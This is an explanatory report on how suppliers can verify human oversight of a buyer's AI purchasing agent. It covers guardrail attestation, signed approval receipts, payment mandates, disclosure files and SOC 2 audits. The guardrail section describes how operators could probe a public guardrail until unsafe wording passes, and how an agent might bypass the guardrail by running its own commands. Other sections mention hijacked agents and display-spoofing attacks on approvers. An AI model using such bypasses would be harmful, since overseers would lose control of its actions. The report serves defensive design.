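Jin and colleagues used this method to prove that an agent's operator runs a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's messages or actions and blocks unsafe ones. They put a public guardrail around a private agent, so that all the agent's inputs and outputs passed through the guardrail. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in Amazon's cloud. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, other users could ask the agent for an attestation in the chat.

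The researchers then tampered with the system, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. The checks caught all 210 changes. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes every time, so the result shows that the researchers built the system correctly but doesn't show whether it would withstand an inventive attacker.

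Running the guardrail in a protected environment made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. In one test, the average response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. Creating an attestation added a tenth of a second. The server cost about 18 times as much, at $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $138 instead of $7.50 over a 30-day month. This is mainly because the protected environment holds all of the guardrail's software in memory and so needs a larger machine. A company that places $15,000 orders could afford the extra cost, and it would hardly notice the delay in a negotiation that lasts several days.

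Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model that screens text for unsafe content. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Nearly half of the unsafe examples could therefore have passed with valid proof that the guardrail had run. A malicious operator could get even more unsafe content through, because anyone can practise against a public guardrail until they find wording that gets past it. The researchers warn operators not to advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety.

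They also note that the private agent may be able to bypass the public guardrail program if it can run its own commands inside the protected environment. To prevent this, they suggest letting the operator load only text instructions after the environment has hashed the program.

An approval rule is easier to enforce than content safety. A program that holds orders above $10,000 only compares two numbers, so it wouldn't have Llama Guard's accuracy problem. But the supplier needs the guardrail's code and configuration to compute the hash, and a limit written into either would be visible to everyone. If the buyer loaded the limit privately, the attestation would show that the program applied a limit but not what the limit was.

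As a compromise, the organisation could publish a ceiling, say $25,000, and keep its actual limit private. Allen and colleagues explain that trusted hardware can hide chosen parts of a process and reveal only selected results. The public program could be written to run only if the private limit was below the ceiling. Suppliers would then know that a person has to approve any order above $25,000.

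None of this would have prevented the mistake in the server purchase, because the program would have applied the outdated $20,000 limit and issued a valid attestation for the $15,000 order. The supplier would also have to trust the maker of the hardware or the cloud company that runs it. Jin and colleagues prefer this to trusting an additional auditor, since the operator already depends on the cloud company.

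### An approval receipt for the server order

A program that holds an order until it receives a message saying "approved" can't verify that a manager sent the message. Approval receipts address this by having the manager sign the order herself. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an Internet-Draft, sets out a detailed format for these receipts.

Suppose the buying agent agrees to buy ten servers for $15,000, and the supplier won't ship without an approval. The supplier's system issues a random identifier for this approval. The buyer's approval software then writes the order in a standard form and computes its hash. It puts the hash into an approval request, together with the identifier, the supplier's web address, the approver, the rule that applies and an expiry time. In Schrock's sample request, the approver has 15 minutes.

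The agent can't approve its own order; the request goes to the procurement manager's phone. The phone has to display the order from the same data that the software hashed, because someone could falsify a separate description. The manager confirms with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the request with a key that the company running the approval software doesn't have. If she refuses, she signs the refusal, so it also leaves a record.

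The buyer sends the supplier the order, the signed request and evidence that the manager's key is in the buyer's directory of approvers. The supplier's system recomputes the hashes and confirms that the order matches the one it is about to ship. It then checks the signature, the expiry time, its own address and the identifier it issued. If someone has changed ten servers to eleven, the hashes won't match and the supplier should refuse. If the buyer's directory is offline when the system needs to check whether the manager's key is still valid, the result is "indeterminate" and the supplier should wait. Once the system accepts the approval, it records the approval as used so that nobody can attach it to a second shipment.

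A supplier has to know whose approval counts, because a hijacked agent could otherwise name an approver with no authority over purchases. Schrock requires the checker to establish who has that authority independently of whoever presents the approval. This is easy inside one company, but a supplier doesn't know the buyer's internal rules. It could rely on a server that the buyer runs for this purpose, or the two companies could list the approvers in their contract. Even proof for a single order may therefore require the buyer to disclose a small part of its oversight configuration.

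The receipt also protects less well against a dishonest buyer than against a rogue agent. The buyer's organisation controls the directory, and Schrock accepts that a receipt can't prove which person is behind an approver's name. A buyer could deceive its suppliers by registering a junior employee's phone under the manager's name and having the employee approve everything.

Schrock has narrowed the draft's claims, which makes them easier to defend. In the early July version, Schrock promised proof that "a specific action was approved by an authorized human, exactly once". In the August version, Schrock promises only that a registered key signed the action, and that nobody can use the approval twice within systems that share a record of used approvals.

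In July 2026, an outside developer's checking software for the proposal passed 164 test cases from an older set of tests. The package that the buyer sends before the order goes through has one implementation, and its 27 test cases come from the same project. Rules such as the ban on self-approval also hold in mathematical models of the format. None of this shows that trading partners use the software. The draft's status page listed the August proposal as an individual submission, and the latest version expires on 17 February 2027.

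### What the approver saw

A signature can be valid even if the manager saw a different order from the one she signed. Malicious software could make her phone display "1 server, $1,500" while the phone signs the $15,000 order. Schrock calls this kind of attack the format's most serious risk.

*OASNT* (Thallapelly, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes that the phone also sign a hash of the text it displayed. Fixed rules turn an order into display text, so the supplier can work out what the manager should have seen, hash it and compare the two hashes. The supplier must refuse an approval that lacks this second hash, even if the first one matches the order. Each approval works once, and Thallapelly recommends that it expire within two minutes. Schrock has since added an optional check of the displayed text and credits Thallapelly's analysis for prompting it.

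The second hash covers the text that the software prepared for the screen, so a thoroughly compromised phone could still display something else. OASNT requires the phone to report whether its software is intact, but Thallapelly acknowledges that a compromised phone could send a false report. He also says that a valid approval doesn't prove that anyone read or understood the text.

The text can be accurate when the manager approves it and wrong by the time the supplier acts. For example, the order might include the line "Remaining budget: $18,000", and another purchase might use up most of it a minute later. Every hash would still match, so Thallapelly says that the system carrying out the action must check such figures again.

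An older proposal, *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), describes a signed object that a person could use to confirm an agent's proposed action. Protocols such as A2A could carry this object. The person could also give a tool private information without showing it to the agent. The draft was last updated in October 2025 and expired in April 2026.

*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026), a July draft, reports that CHEQ never settled the format of the signature on its confirmations. It also lists eleven proposals that leave room for a person's approval without defining what belongs there. Schrock would fill that space with either the signed approval or its hash, and would give no weight to a bare statement that "a human approved". The draft, which expires on 4 January 2027, is offered to the developers of those eleven formats to correct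 or adopt, so a format's inclusion in the list doesn't mean its developers have agreed to use the draft.

### Payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, has more backing. It lets a shopper's agent prove to a merchant that the shopper authorised a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two signed documents called mandates. The merchant receives the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive the payment mandate.

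If the shopper is present, she sees the final basket and signs both mandates. Otherwise, she signs a set of conditions in advance, and the agent later signs the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000. The merchant can tell from the signature whether the shopper approved this purchase or only the conditions for it. An earlier version of the documentation described the payment mandate as a way to tell the card network and issuer whether a person was present.

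In one variant in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent signs instead of the shopper. The merchant then has that company's word that the shopper agreed, which is weaker evidence if the agent made a mistake and the same company built it.

To avoid revealing limits, AP2 puts the shopper's budget in the payment mandate and lets the agent show each company only the conditions that company needs to check. A merchant can confirm that the shopper asked for two tickets near the stage without learning that she would have paid $1,000. A buyer of servers could keep its approval limit from a supplier in the same way. But AP2 allows one company to play several roles, and a merchant that also supplied the shopper's payment credentials could see the budget. A buyer would have to check who handles the payment before relying on this separation.

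AP2 also lets a merchant require the shopper to return and confirm, for example when the merchant isn't sure it can meet her conditions. However, the protocol's roles don't include a manager who approves an employee's purchase. If an employee signs a $15,000 order, the mandate shows that he agreed to it, but his employer may have required someone else's approval.

The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, announced in April that it would draw on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent for new standards on purchases by agents. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a system for online shopping through agents, and its *AP2 Mandates* describes how businesses that use the protocol can advertise that they accept mandates. These are the clearest signs of adoption among the approval formats, but they don't show how many purchases use the formats.

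### Comparing the proofs

The table compares what a supplier could learn from each kind of proof, assuming that every check succeeds.

| Proof | What the supplier learns | What it still doesn't know | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | A known program produced this order | Whether the program's rules are adequate, or whether a person saw the order | Working demonstration with public code |
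| Schrock's receipt | Someone approved this exact order with a registered key | Who held the phone and what it displayed, unless the supplier also checks the display | Individual draft with test software |
| OASNT approval | The same, plus the text that the phone prepared for display | Whether anyone read the text, or whether someone had hacked the phone | Individual draft with worked examples |
| CHEQ confirmation | A person confirmed the proposed action | How to check the signature, which the draft left undefined | Expired |
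| AP2 mandate | Whether the user approved this purchase or only its conditions | Whether the user's employer had authorised him to buy | Version 0.2, with FIDO working on standards |

A buyer could combine several of these. An attested program could refuse to send any order above the limit without a valid receipt, and the receipt could include a hash of the displayed text. The supplier would then have good evidence that the rule ran, that someone with the manager's key approved the order, and that the phone had prepared the right text, but no evidence that the manager thought about the order. A later section covers how carefully people approve requests in practice.

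A supplier can require a receipt for every order it fills, but it still wouldn't know whether the buyer's agent places unsupervised orders with other suppliers. Schrock distinguishes three levels of enforcement. At the strongest, the system that carries out an action refuses to proceed without approval. At the middle level, separate software checks for approval, but an operator who controls its code can bypass it. At the weakest, receipts only record approvals, and nothing stops an unapproved action. Schrock wants each receipt to show which level applies, but the software doesn't do this yet.

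Receipts may accidentally reveal something about the rest of the configuration. After an order goes through, Schrock's format adds the approval to a log and records the log's size in the receipt. Suppose the log belongs to the buyer alone and grows by 4,000 approvals over 20 working days. If the supplier knows that the buyer has two approvers and each order needs one of them, it can calculate that each handles about 100 orders a day. That is a better reason to doubt the approvers' attention than anything the buyer is likely to publish voluntarily.

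### When proof for one order is enough

A supplier doesn't need full details of how the buyer oversees its agent if the supplier's possible loss comes from one order and it can wait for proof before shipping. A company selling servers, for example, needs to know that someone with authority approved the order, but has little use for the exact limit, the monitoring schedule or the procedure for stopping the agent.

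The supplier also has to be able to ask for the proof. In the original server purchase, the agent believed its limit was $20,000, so it wouldn't have requested approval for a $15,000 order and would have had no receipt to send. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes letting the service that receives a request demand approval for that particular operation. A server then obtains the approval from a person or organisation with the authority to give it. If the supplier had demanded approval for every order above $5,000, a manager would have seen the order regardless of what the agent believed its limit was.

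The drawback is that the supplier decides how often the buyer's manager has to approve something. Suppose 30 of a buyer's monthly orders exceed its own $10,000 limit, but 90 exceed $5,000. If all its suppliers require approval above $5,000, the manager will receive three times as many requests and probably read each one less carefully. For this reason, Schrock advises companies to reserve signed approvals for rare, high-risk actions.

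Proof that a single action was overseen is less useful when the relationship continues after the order. If a supplier gives the buyer's agent confidential product plans, the agent could leak them in a message that the supplier never sees. If the supplier ships on credit, the agent could spend the buyer's money elsewhere before the invoice is due. The supplier therefore has reason to ask who monitors the agent and who can stop it, which it can't learn from a receipt for the server order.

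Receipts also reveal information about the buyer's staff. Schrock's sample identifies the approver as "jchen-controller" and shows that the signature came three and a half minutes after the request. From a year of weekly receipts, a supplier could infer when the approver works, how quickly they approve orders and who covers for them on holiday.

The same sample reveals an approval limit, because it names the applicable rule "wires-over-100k". A neutral name such as "rule 12" would avoid this, but the receipt also contains a hash of the rule. If the supplier knew the rest of the wording, it could try every round number until it found a matching hash. The buyer can prevent this by adding secret random text to the rule. Even then, a supplier that received receipts for orders of $10,500 but never for orders of $9,800 could guess the limit. Random reviews of smaller orders would make this pattern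 less clear.

Schrock's July draft gives staff more privacy. The buyer can send only the receipt's hash and keep the receipt, which includes the approver's name, until someone needs it. The hash fixes the contents, so the buyer can't later substitute a different approval. This suits a supplier that only wants evidence in case of a dispute. A supplier that wants proof before shipping has to see the receipt itself, because under Schrock's rules an approval doesn't count until the checker has the evidence. For those orders, the buyer could identify the approver by a code number and keep the list of names to itself. The supplier would lose little, since the receipt can't prove who the approver is.

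## Measurements of what organisations publish voluntarily

A deployer could write and post a text file about its oversight in an afternoon, whereas receipts and attestation need special software on both sides of a deal. But the deployer might leave most of the file blank or forget to update it. Companies already publish similar documents about their security contacts, AI models and agent products, and researchers have counted which parts the companies fill in.

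### A file with two required fields

A security.txt file tells people where to report a security flaw in a website. *RFC 9116*, written by Foudil and Shafranovich and published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in 2022, defines the format. A site serves the file over an encrypted connection at a fixed address, /.well-known/security.txt. The file must contain a contact, such as an email address or web form, and a date after which readers should stop relying on it. *RFC 9116* recommends a date less than a year away and warns that having no file may be better than having one with stale information.

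A complete file can therefore be two lines long. Optional fields include an encryption key, security job openings and a link to the site's policy on reports. None of them describes the site's defences, so an attacker who reads the file learns little more than an email address. The file also commits the publisher to little, since it doesn't give anyone permission to test the site or promise a reply.

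Even so, few sites have one. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found valid files on 9,927 of the 819,002 popular sites that responded to its crawl, or 1.2%. That was only about 10% more files than in 2022.

Other crawls show faster growth. Findlay and Abdou (2022) found files on about 0.49% of the top million domains. URIports, a company that monitors websites, found them on 0.7% in April 2024 and 1.25% in 2025. HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how people build websites, found them on 1% in 2024 and 1.82% of desktop sites in 2025. The crawls cover different sites and may count different files as valid, so the rate of growth is uncertain. In every crawl, more than 98% of sites had no file.

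If oversight files were equally rare, a supplier with 200 business customers would find files for two or three of them. It couldn't reasonably treat the lack of a file from the others as a sign of weak oversight.

### Missing and expired dates

Many sites that publish a security.txt file get it wrong. URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) found that 44% of files met the format's rules. The expiry date was missing from 45% of files and had passed in 13%, so well over half gave readers no current date. These figures were an improvement on the year before, when URIports' *Security.txt Adoption and Frequent Implementation Mistakes* reported that 19% of files met the rules and 18% had expired.

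HTTP Archive's results are better but show the same weakness. In 2025, 95% of the files on desktop sites had a contact and 75% had an expiry date, up from 51% a year earlier. Both fields are compulsory and take seconds to fill in. Organisations may omit the expiry date more often because it mostly commits them to updating the file the next year, whereas the contact is the file's whole purpose.

A related proposal puts the contact in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that it covers a company's whole domain. *DNS Security TXT, Five Years On* (2026) reports that the proposal's developers have made an expiry date compulsory because they consider a stale contact worse than none. They found only 181 domains using the format.

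### Germany's largest companies

Large companies are much more likely to publish a security.txt file. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (Neef, Schlunke and Hennig, 2025) checked the 40 companies in the DAX, Germany's main stock index. Ten had a file in 2023, and 35 had one in January 2025.

New EU cybersecurity laws probably contributed. Only eight companies answered Neef and colleagues' questions, but two cited legal compliance as a reason for accepting outside reports. The researchers also can't rule out that their 2023 survey prompted some companies to act. Either way, these companies had more reason to publish than the owner of an ordinary website.

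One company said it had posted the file first and was still setting up a process for handling reports. Seven of the companies that had neither a file nor a public reporting programme in 2023 had a file but still no programme by 2025. A deployer might likewise publish an address for agent incidents before assigning anyone to read the messages.

### Useful reports and junk

Published contacts seem to help outsiders reach the right people. When Neef and colleagues emailed companies' security teams, they had published addresses for ten companies and guessed the address for 26 others, using "security@" and the company's domain. Twelve of the guessed addresses bounced. All four completed questionnaires from that round came from the ten published addresses. Companies that publish an address may simply be more responsive, but even a responsive company can't reply to a message that bounces.

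KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, describes a case in which its author learned that criminals had stolen login details for a large clothing retailer's network. The retailer had no security.txt file, and its mail system blocked the message he sent to a guessed address.

Files written for another purpose can help too. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) describes a campaign to warn websites and advertising companies about a problem affecting them. About 80% of the messages arrived, a higher rate than in earlier campaigns. The researchers suspect the rate was higher because they took addresses from files that websites and advertising networks publish for the advertising trade. A site can lose advertising revenue if its file is wrong, so it has a reason to check the file occasionally.

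Foudil told KrebsOnSecurity that organisations that publish a security.txt file are "going to get flooded" with poor reports, often from people who run an automated scanner and hope for a fee. He also said that universities, which tend to have old systems, had received many valuable reports. Among the five German companies that gave Neef and colleagues a figure, three said at least 80% of the reports they received were valid, and one said 20% to 40%. These are impressions from a handful of organisations, and none is based on a comparison of reports before and after a site added the file.

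AI has since made vulnerability reports much easier to write. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. According to It's FOSS (2026), they had received seven reports in 16 hours, and they rewrote their security.txt file in blunt terms. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026), who leads curl, writes that by October he was receiving large numbers of good reports, which take longer to assess than bad ones. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Google paused product reports to its open-source bounty programme that same month because of invalid AI-generated submissions. Both projects had offered money for reports, so a file that only lists a contact should attract fewer bad ones.

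Valsorda (2026) argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that vulnerability reports from outsiders have lost much of their value, because developers can find the same flaws by running the same AI models themselves. That argument is weaker for incidents involving agents. For example, a supplier that has received the same order twice may know of a problem that the buyer's own tools have missed.

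### Model cards

Model cards require much more than a security.txt file, which contains facts that the publisher already knows. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each trained AI model. Its nine sections cover the model's basic details, intended use, factors that could affect its performance, the measures used to test it, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results should show how well the model works for different groups of people, so that a good average doesn't hide poor performance for one group.

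Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the idea and gave each model a page for its card. In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 of these cards. Fewer than half of the models on the site had one, but the models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads.

About 74% of the cards had something in the section on training, compared with 17% for limitations, 15% for evaluation and 2% for environmental impact. Developers can describe training from memory, and users want to know about it. Evaluation takes work, and a frank list of limitations could put users off.

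Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found that adding them was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This suggests some developers leave a card blank even when filling it in would help them. But downloading a free model is a much smaller commitment than shipping $15,000 of servers, so a supplier might respond less to a fuller description.

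### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies behind the largest models, whether or not they publish model cards. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 indicators of what it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
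|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. The researchers asked companies to submit information about themselves, and the average company disclosed new information on nearly 17 indicators. Some of the earlier gaps in disclosure were therefore easy to fill, since companies had the information and were willing to publish it when asked by researchers who scored them publicly.

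The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers changed many of the indicators, adding some on monitoring and use, and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the average would probably have moved even if no company had changed its behaviour. But the scores of some companies that appeared in both editions also dropped, including Meta's, from 60 to 31, and Mistral's, from 55 to 18. The researchers concluded that transparency had got worse.

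xAI and Midjourney scored 14 in the same edition, but IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models after release and with what effects. Oversight of agents is closest to that last subject, because it also concerns what happens once the software is in use.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

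*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) comes closest to measuring disclosure about oversight. It records 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely used agent products as of 31 December 2025. The products were 12 chat assistants (such as Claude Code), five browser agents (such as Perplexity's Comet) and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

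The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behaved. They gave each developer four weeks to correct its entry. About a quarter replied in some form, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The Transparency Index got a much stronger response in 2024, although it had asked companies for new information and this project mainly asked for corrections.

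Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of the gaps were in the eight fields on safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty, compared with 92 of 1,110 in the other fields. The business platforms, which a purchasing department would be most likely to use, had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%.

| What the developer documents | Agents, of 30 |
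|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A bounty or other process for reporting flaws | 18 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, as well as the model inside it | 4 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Approval features vary with the type of product. Three coding tools request approval before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents do so only before high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Five products let the user watch critical actions live, but 12 offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. For many business platforms, the public documents don't make clear whether customers can monitor individual runs.

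An empty entry doesn't prove that a feature is missing. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" when they found no information and "none" when they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A developer may also test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private.

The index's main limitation for a counterparty is that it describes products. HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, requires approval by default when a business creates an agent, but an agent that starts automatically can run in the background without approval. So a supplier that knows its customer uses Breeze still doesn't know whether a person approves the customer's orders. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which can fully see what the other contributes.

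### Four measures compared

Anyone can publish a security.txt file or a model card, but researchers choose which companies and products the two indexes cover. The table therefore gives the size of each index instead of an adoption rate.

| | How many publish | How complete the entries are | How soon they go stale | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| security.txt | About 1.2% of popular websites, but 35 of 40 large German companies | 95% have a contact, 75% an expiry date | Within a year if the publisher follows the advice; 13% had expired in 2025 | Software can check the format, but not whether anyone reads the messages |
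| Model cards | Fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face | 74% cover training, 15% evaluation | No required expiry date, so a card can outlast the facts in it | Usually nobody |
| Transparency Index | 13 companies in 2025 | An average of 40 out of 100 | When a company releases a new main model | Researchers score what companies disclose |
| AI Agent Index | 30 products | 83% of all entries, 44% of those on safety | When a developer changes its product | Researchers check documents, but not the agents' behaviour |

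Publishers mostly fill in facts they already have that help someone use or buy what they offer, such as a contact, a training method or a stop button. Certificates fit this pattern, since 25 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have documented compliance with an outside standard, often one that business customers ask for. Publishers tend to leave out anything that requires a test or might embarrass them. Expiry dates fall in between, because they are harmless and easy to provide, but someone has to remember them.

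Default settings can matter more than any of this. Helme found a header for reporting errors on 289,021 sites, and about 97% of them sent the reports to Cloudflare, a web speed and security service that had switched the feature on for its customers. An agent platform could do the same for oversight by generating each customer's oversight file from that customer's live settings and updating it whenever the settings change.

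This would raise adoption and keep the entries current, but a file that appears by default is weak evidence that the deployer is careful. Defaults can also remain in place after they stop being useful. Helme found 163,114 sites still sending an instruction for a browser feature that no longer exists.

### A hypothetical oversight file

Suppose the company in the server purchase published a file called agent-oversight.txt at a fixed address on its website. The table compares seven possible fields with the closest evidence from existing formats. The last column is a forecast that assumes people fill in the file by hand.

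| Field | Sample entry | Closest evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-Contact | agents@buyer.example | 95% of security.txt files have a contact | Nearly always filled in |
| Expires | 30 June 2027 | 75% of security.txt files have a date | Usually filled in, often out of date |
| Stop-Request | A phone number for pausing the agent | 20 of 30 agent products document a way to stop | Often filled in |
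| Approval-Rule | "A manager approves purchases above a set limit" | 37% of security.txt files link to a policy | Sometimes filled in, often vaguely |
| Approval-Limit | $10,000 | No close equivalent | Rarely filled in, and soon wrong |
| Reviewer-Test | "Caught 18 of 20 planted errors" | 15% of model cards cover evaluation | Mostly blank, except for good scores |
| Outside-Check | The auditor's name and the date | 3 of 30 agents have documented outside testing | Mostly blank |

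The fields deployers would probably complete are therefore the least informative about whether anyone reads the orders. A supplier would learn the most from the reviewer test, but few deployers would publish one unless a customer or a law required it. Publishing the exact limit has the further problem that suppliers and fraudsters could exploit it.

A realistic public file would have only two required fields, the contact and the expiry date, and deployers would be encouraged to add the general approval rule and a way to request a stop. The ai-safety.txt proposal makes every field optional, so readers can't count on finding any particular one. Suppliers could ask for test results and audit reports privately. An annual expiry date suits an email address but not an approval limit, which can change within days, as it did in the server purchase.

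The file should also let deployers enter "none", so readers can tell a missing safeguard from a skipped question. Few deployers would volunteer that they have never tested their reviewers, but a marketplace could require its members to answer and could ask for evidence.

*terms.txt* (2026) dismisses security.txt and similar files as "declarations with nothing behind them". That criticism applies to an approval rule, because a supplier can't tell from reading it whether the organisation follows it, but anyone can test a contact address by writing to it and seeing whether a person answers. A marketplace could send every member a test message each quarter and flag the addresses that bounce or go unanswered, at almost no cost.

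Publishing an oversight file is pointless if no supplier reads it. Some websites publish llms.txt, a file that describes the site to AI systems. The web archive Common Crawl (2026) cites a study of 137,210 domains by the marketing software company Ahrefs. In that study, 28% of the domains had the file, and 97% of those files never received a request. Oversight files could also go unread unless suppliers' software looks for them, for example before accepting a first order from a new customer.

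## Evidence from SOC 2 reports, seals and certificates

A supplier that learns little from a buyer's public file can ask for proof that an outsider has checked the buyer's controls. American software companies usually respond with a SOC 2 report, which is an accountant's examination of a service provider's controls. Other companies hold certificates under international standards, and some now hold certificates designed for AI agents. All of these involve an examiner and a fee, so they should separate careful companies from careless ones better than a text file that is free to publish, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

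### Inside a SOC 2 report

Suppose the buyer in the server purchase rents its purchasing agent from a software vendor that has a SOC 2 report. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the report consists of a description of the vendor's system, a written assertion by the vendor's managers, and the auditor's own report.

The vendor's managers are responsible for the description. The AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, requires it to cover the vendor's main commitments to customers and certain incidents, as Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) explains. If the vendor promises that its agent will never exceed a customer's approval limit, that promise should probably appear in the description, along with any serious failure to keep it.

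In the assertion, the managers state that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the relevant criteria. Without an auditor's opinion, the document would be only a self-declaration. In Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, an auditor recalls reading a "SOC 2" that a vendor had written entirely by itself. It had a description, an assertion and a list of controls, but no opinion from an accounting firm.

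Auditors judge the controls against the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) notes that managers choose which categories and what period the examination covers. Processing integrity is the category closest to human approval, since it includes whether the system processes only authorised transactions. A vendor that leaves out that category could get a clean report on security even if the auditor never looked at how the agent handles large orders.

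Managers also choose between two types of report. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. If the vendor's software could hold large orders on 1 March but an engineer switched the feature off on 2 March, a Type 1 report dated 1 March would still be accurate. Companies new to SOC 2 often start with Type 1, according to KPMG.

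A Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests and their results. Two hypothetical entries for the vendor might look like this.

| Control | Auditor's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds every order above the customer's limit until an approver signs | Compared order and approval times for 25 orders above the limit | Exception: one order went out four minutes before its approval |
| Staff can stop any running agent within ten minutes | Asked for records of stops during the period | Not tested, because nobody stopped an agent |

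An exception is a case where a control didn't work as described. The auditor can still give a clean opinion after finding one, if the controls as a whole meet the criteria. A supplier that reads only the opinion would miss the early order. Samples can also miss exceptions. If 5% of large orders went out without approval, a random sample of 25 would contain none of them about 28% of the time. A sample of 60 would reduce that to about 5%.

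The second entry shows a common difficulty with emergency controls. If nobody needed to stop an agent during the period, the auditor has nothing to examine. The vendor could solve this by holding a drill.

Only people who understand the system and its risks may use a SOC 2 report. The *Comparison* counts business partners who face risks from interacting with the system among these users, so a supplier that deals with the vendor's agent could reasonably ask for a copy. The vendor would usually want a confidentiality agreement first. The vendor can also publish a SOC 3 report, which anyone may read and which summarises the same kind of examination. It leaves out the detailed tests and results, so a supplier with only this report would not learn of the exception or that the stop was untested.

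The information is also old by the time it arrives. Auditors usually aim to issue the report 30 to 45 days after the period ends, according to KPMG. If a vendor's period ends each December, the new report isn't out yet in January, and the latest one available describes controls as they were more than a year ago. Vendors often cover the gap with another self-declaration, a letter in which managers say that nothing important has changed.

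### The controls a customer must run itself

The vendor's auditor doesn't check everything that the vendor's promises depend on, because some controls are the customer's job. Accountants call these complementary user entity controls. *Complementary User Entity Controls in SOC 2 Reports* quotes the AICPA, which defines them as controls that the vendor, when designing the system, assumed its customers would have, and that are necessary for the vendor to keep its commitments. Linford & Co's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* gives the example of software that lets customers add and remove their own users. The vendor can't know that one of the customer's employees has left, so the customer has to remove the account.

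The report on the rented purchasing agent might include these two entries:

- The customer sets the agent's approval limit, corrects it when company policy changes, and restarts any negotiation already under way so that the agent reads the new limit.
- The customer keeps its list of approvers up to date, appoints a deputy for each absence, and gives approvers enough time to read the requests.

The buyer in the server purchase would have failed the first one, because it left the negotiation running after correcting the limit. The $15,000 order would still have gone out even if the vendor's report had been accurate and free of exceptions.

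A supplier should therefore not treat a clean report on the vendor as evidence about the buyer. The mistake is easy to make because the buyer can truthfully say that its purchasing agent "has a SOC 2". The supplier can still use the list of customer controls to ask the buyer who updates the limit, what happens to negotiations already under way, and who approves orders when the procurement manager is on holiday. If the buyer admitted that nobody updates the limit or approves those orders, the supplier would learn more than it could from the auditor's opinion on the vendor.

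Linford & Co explain that a report also lists controls the vendor expects from its own suppliers, such as the locks at a data centre. For an agent, those suppliers could include the company that provides the language model.

A company buying servers could commission its own examination, but SOC 2 is for organisations that provide services, and here the company is the customer. Any organisation can use the AICPA's separate cybersecurity examination, and anyone may normally read the report. But that report covers how the organisation manages security risks, so it might not mention purchasing approvals.

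### Certificates and later breaches

Little public research compares breaches at companies with and without SOC 2 reports, partly because the reports are confidential. Research on ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, is mostly about why companies adopt it and whether it helps their finances. A simple comparison of breach rates would also be hard to interpret. Companies often seek a certificate because they hold data that attackers want, or because a breach has worried their customers.

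The UK government has a more direct figure for Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic kinds of technical control, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. It reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Organisations that seek the certificate are probably more careful in other ways too, which would account for some of the difference. These controls are also much easier to check than whether a manager is paying attention.

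Insurance data also suggest that the wording of a security claim matters. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Companies that "hardened" their systems, for example by removing unneeded features, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a phone code, helped only if a company used it for all sensitive data, remote access and administrator accounts. Even then, it was associated with a much smaller reduction in risk than hardening.

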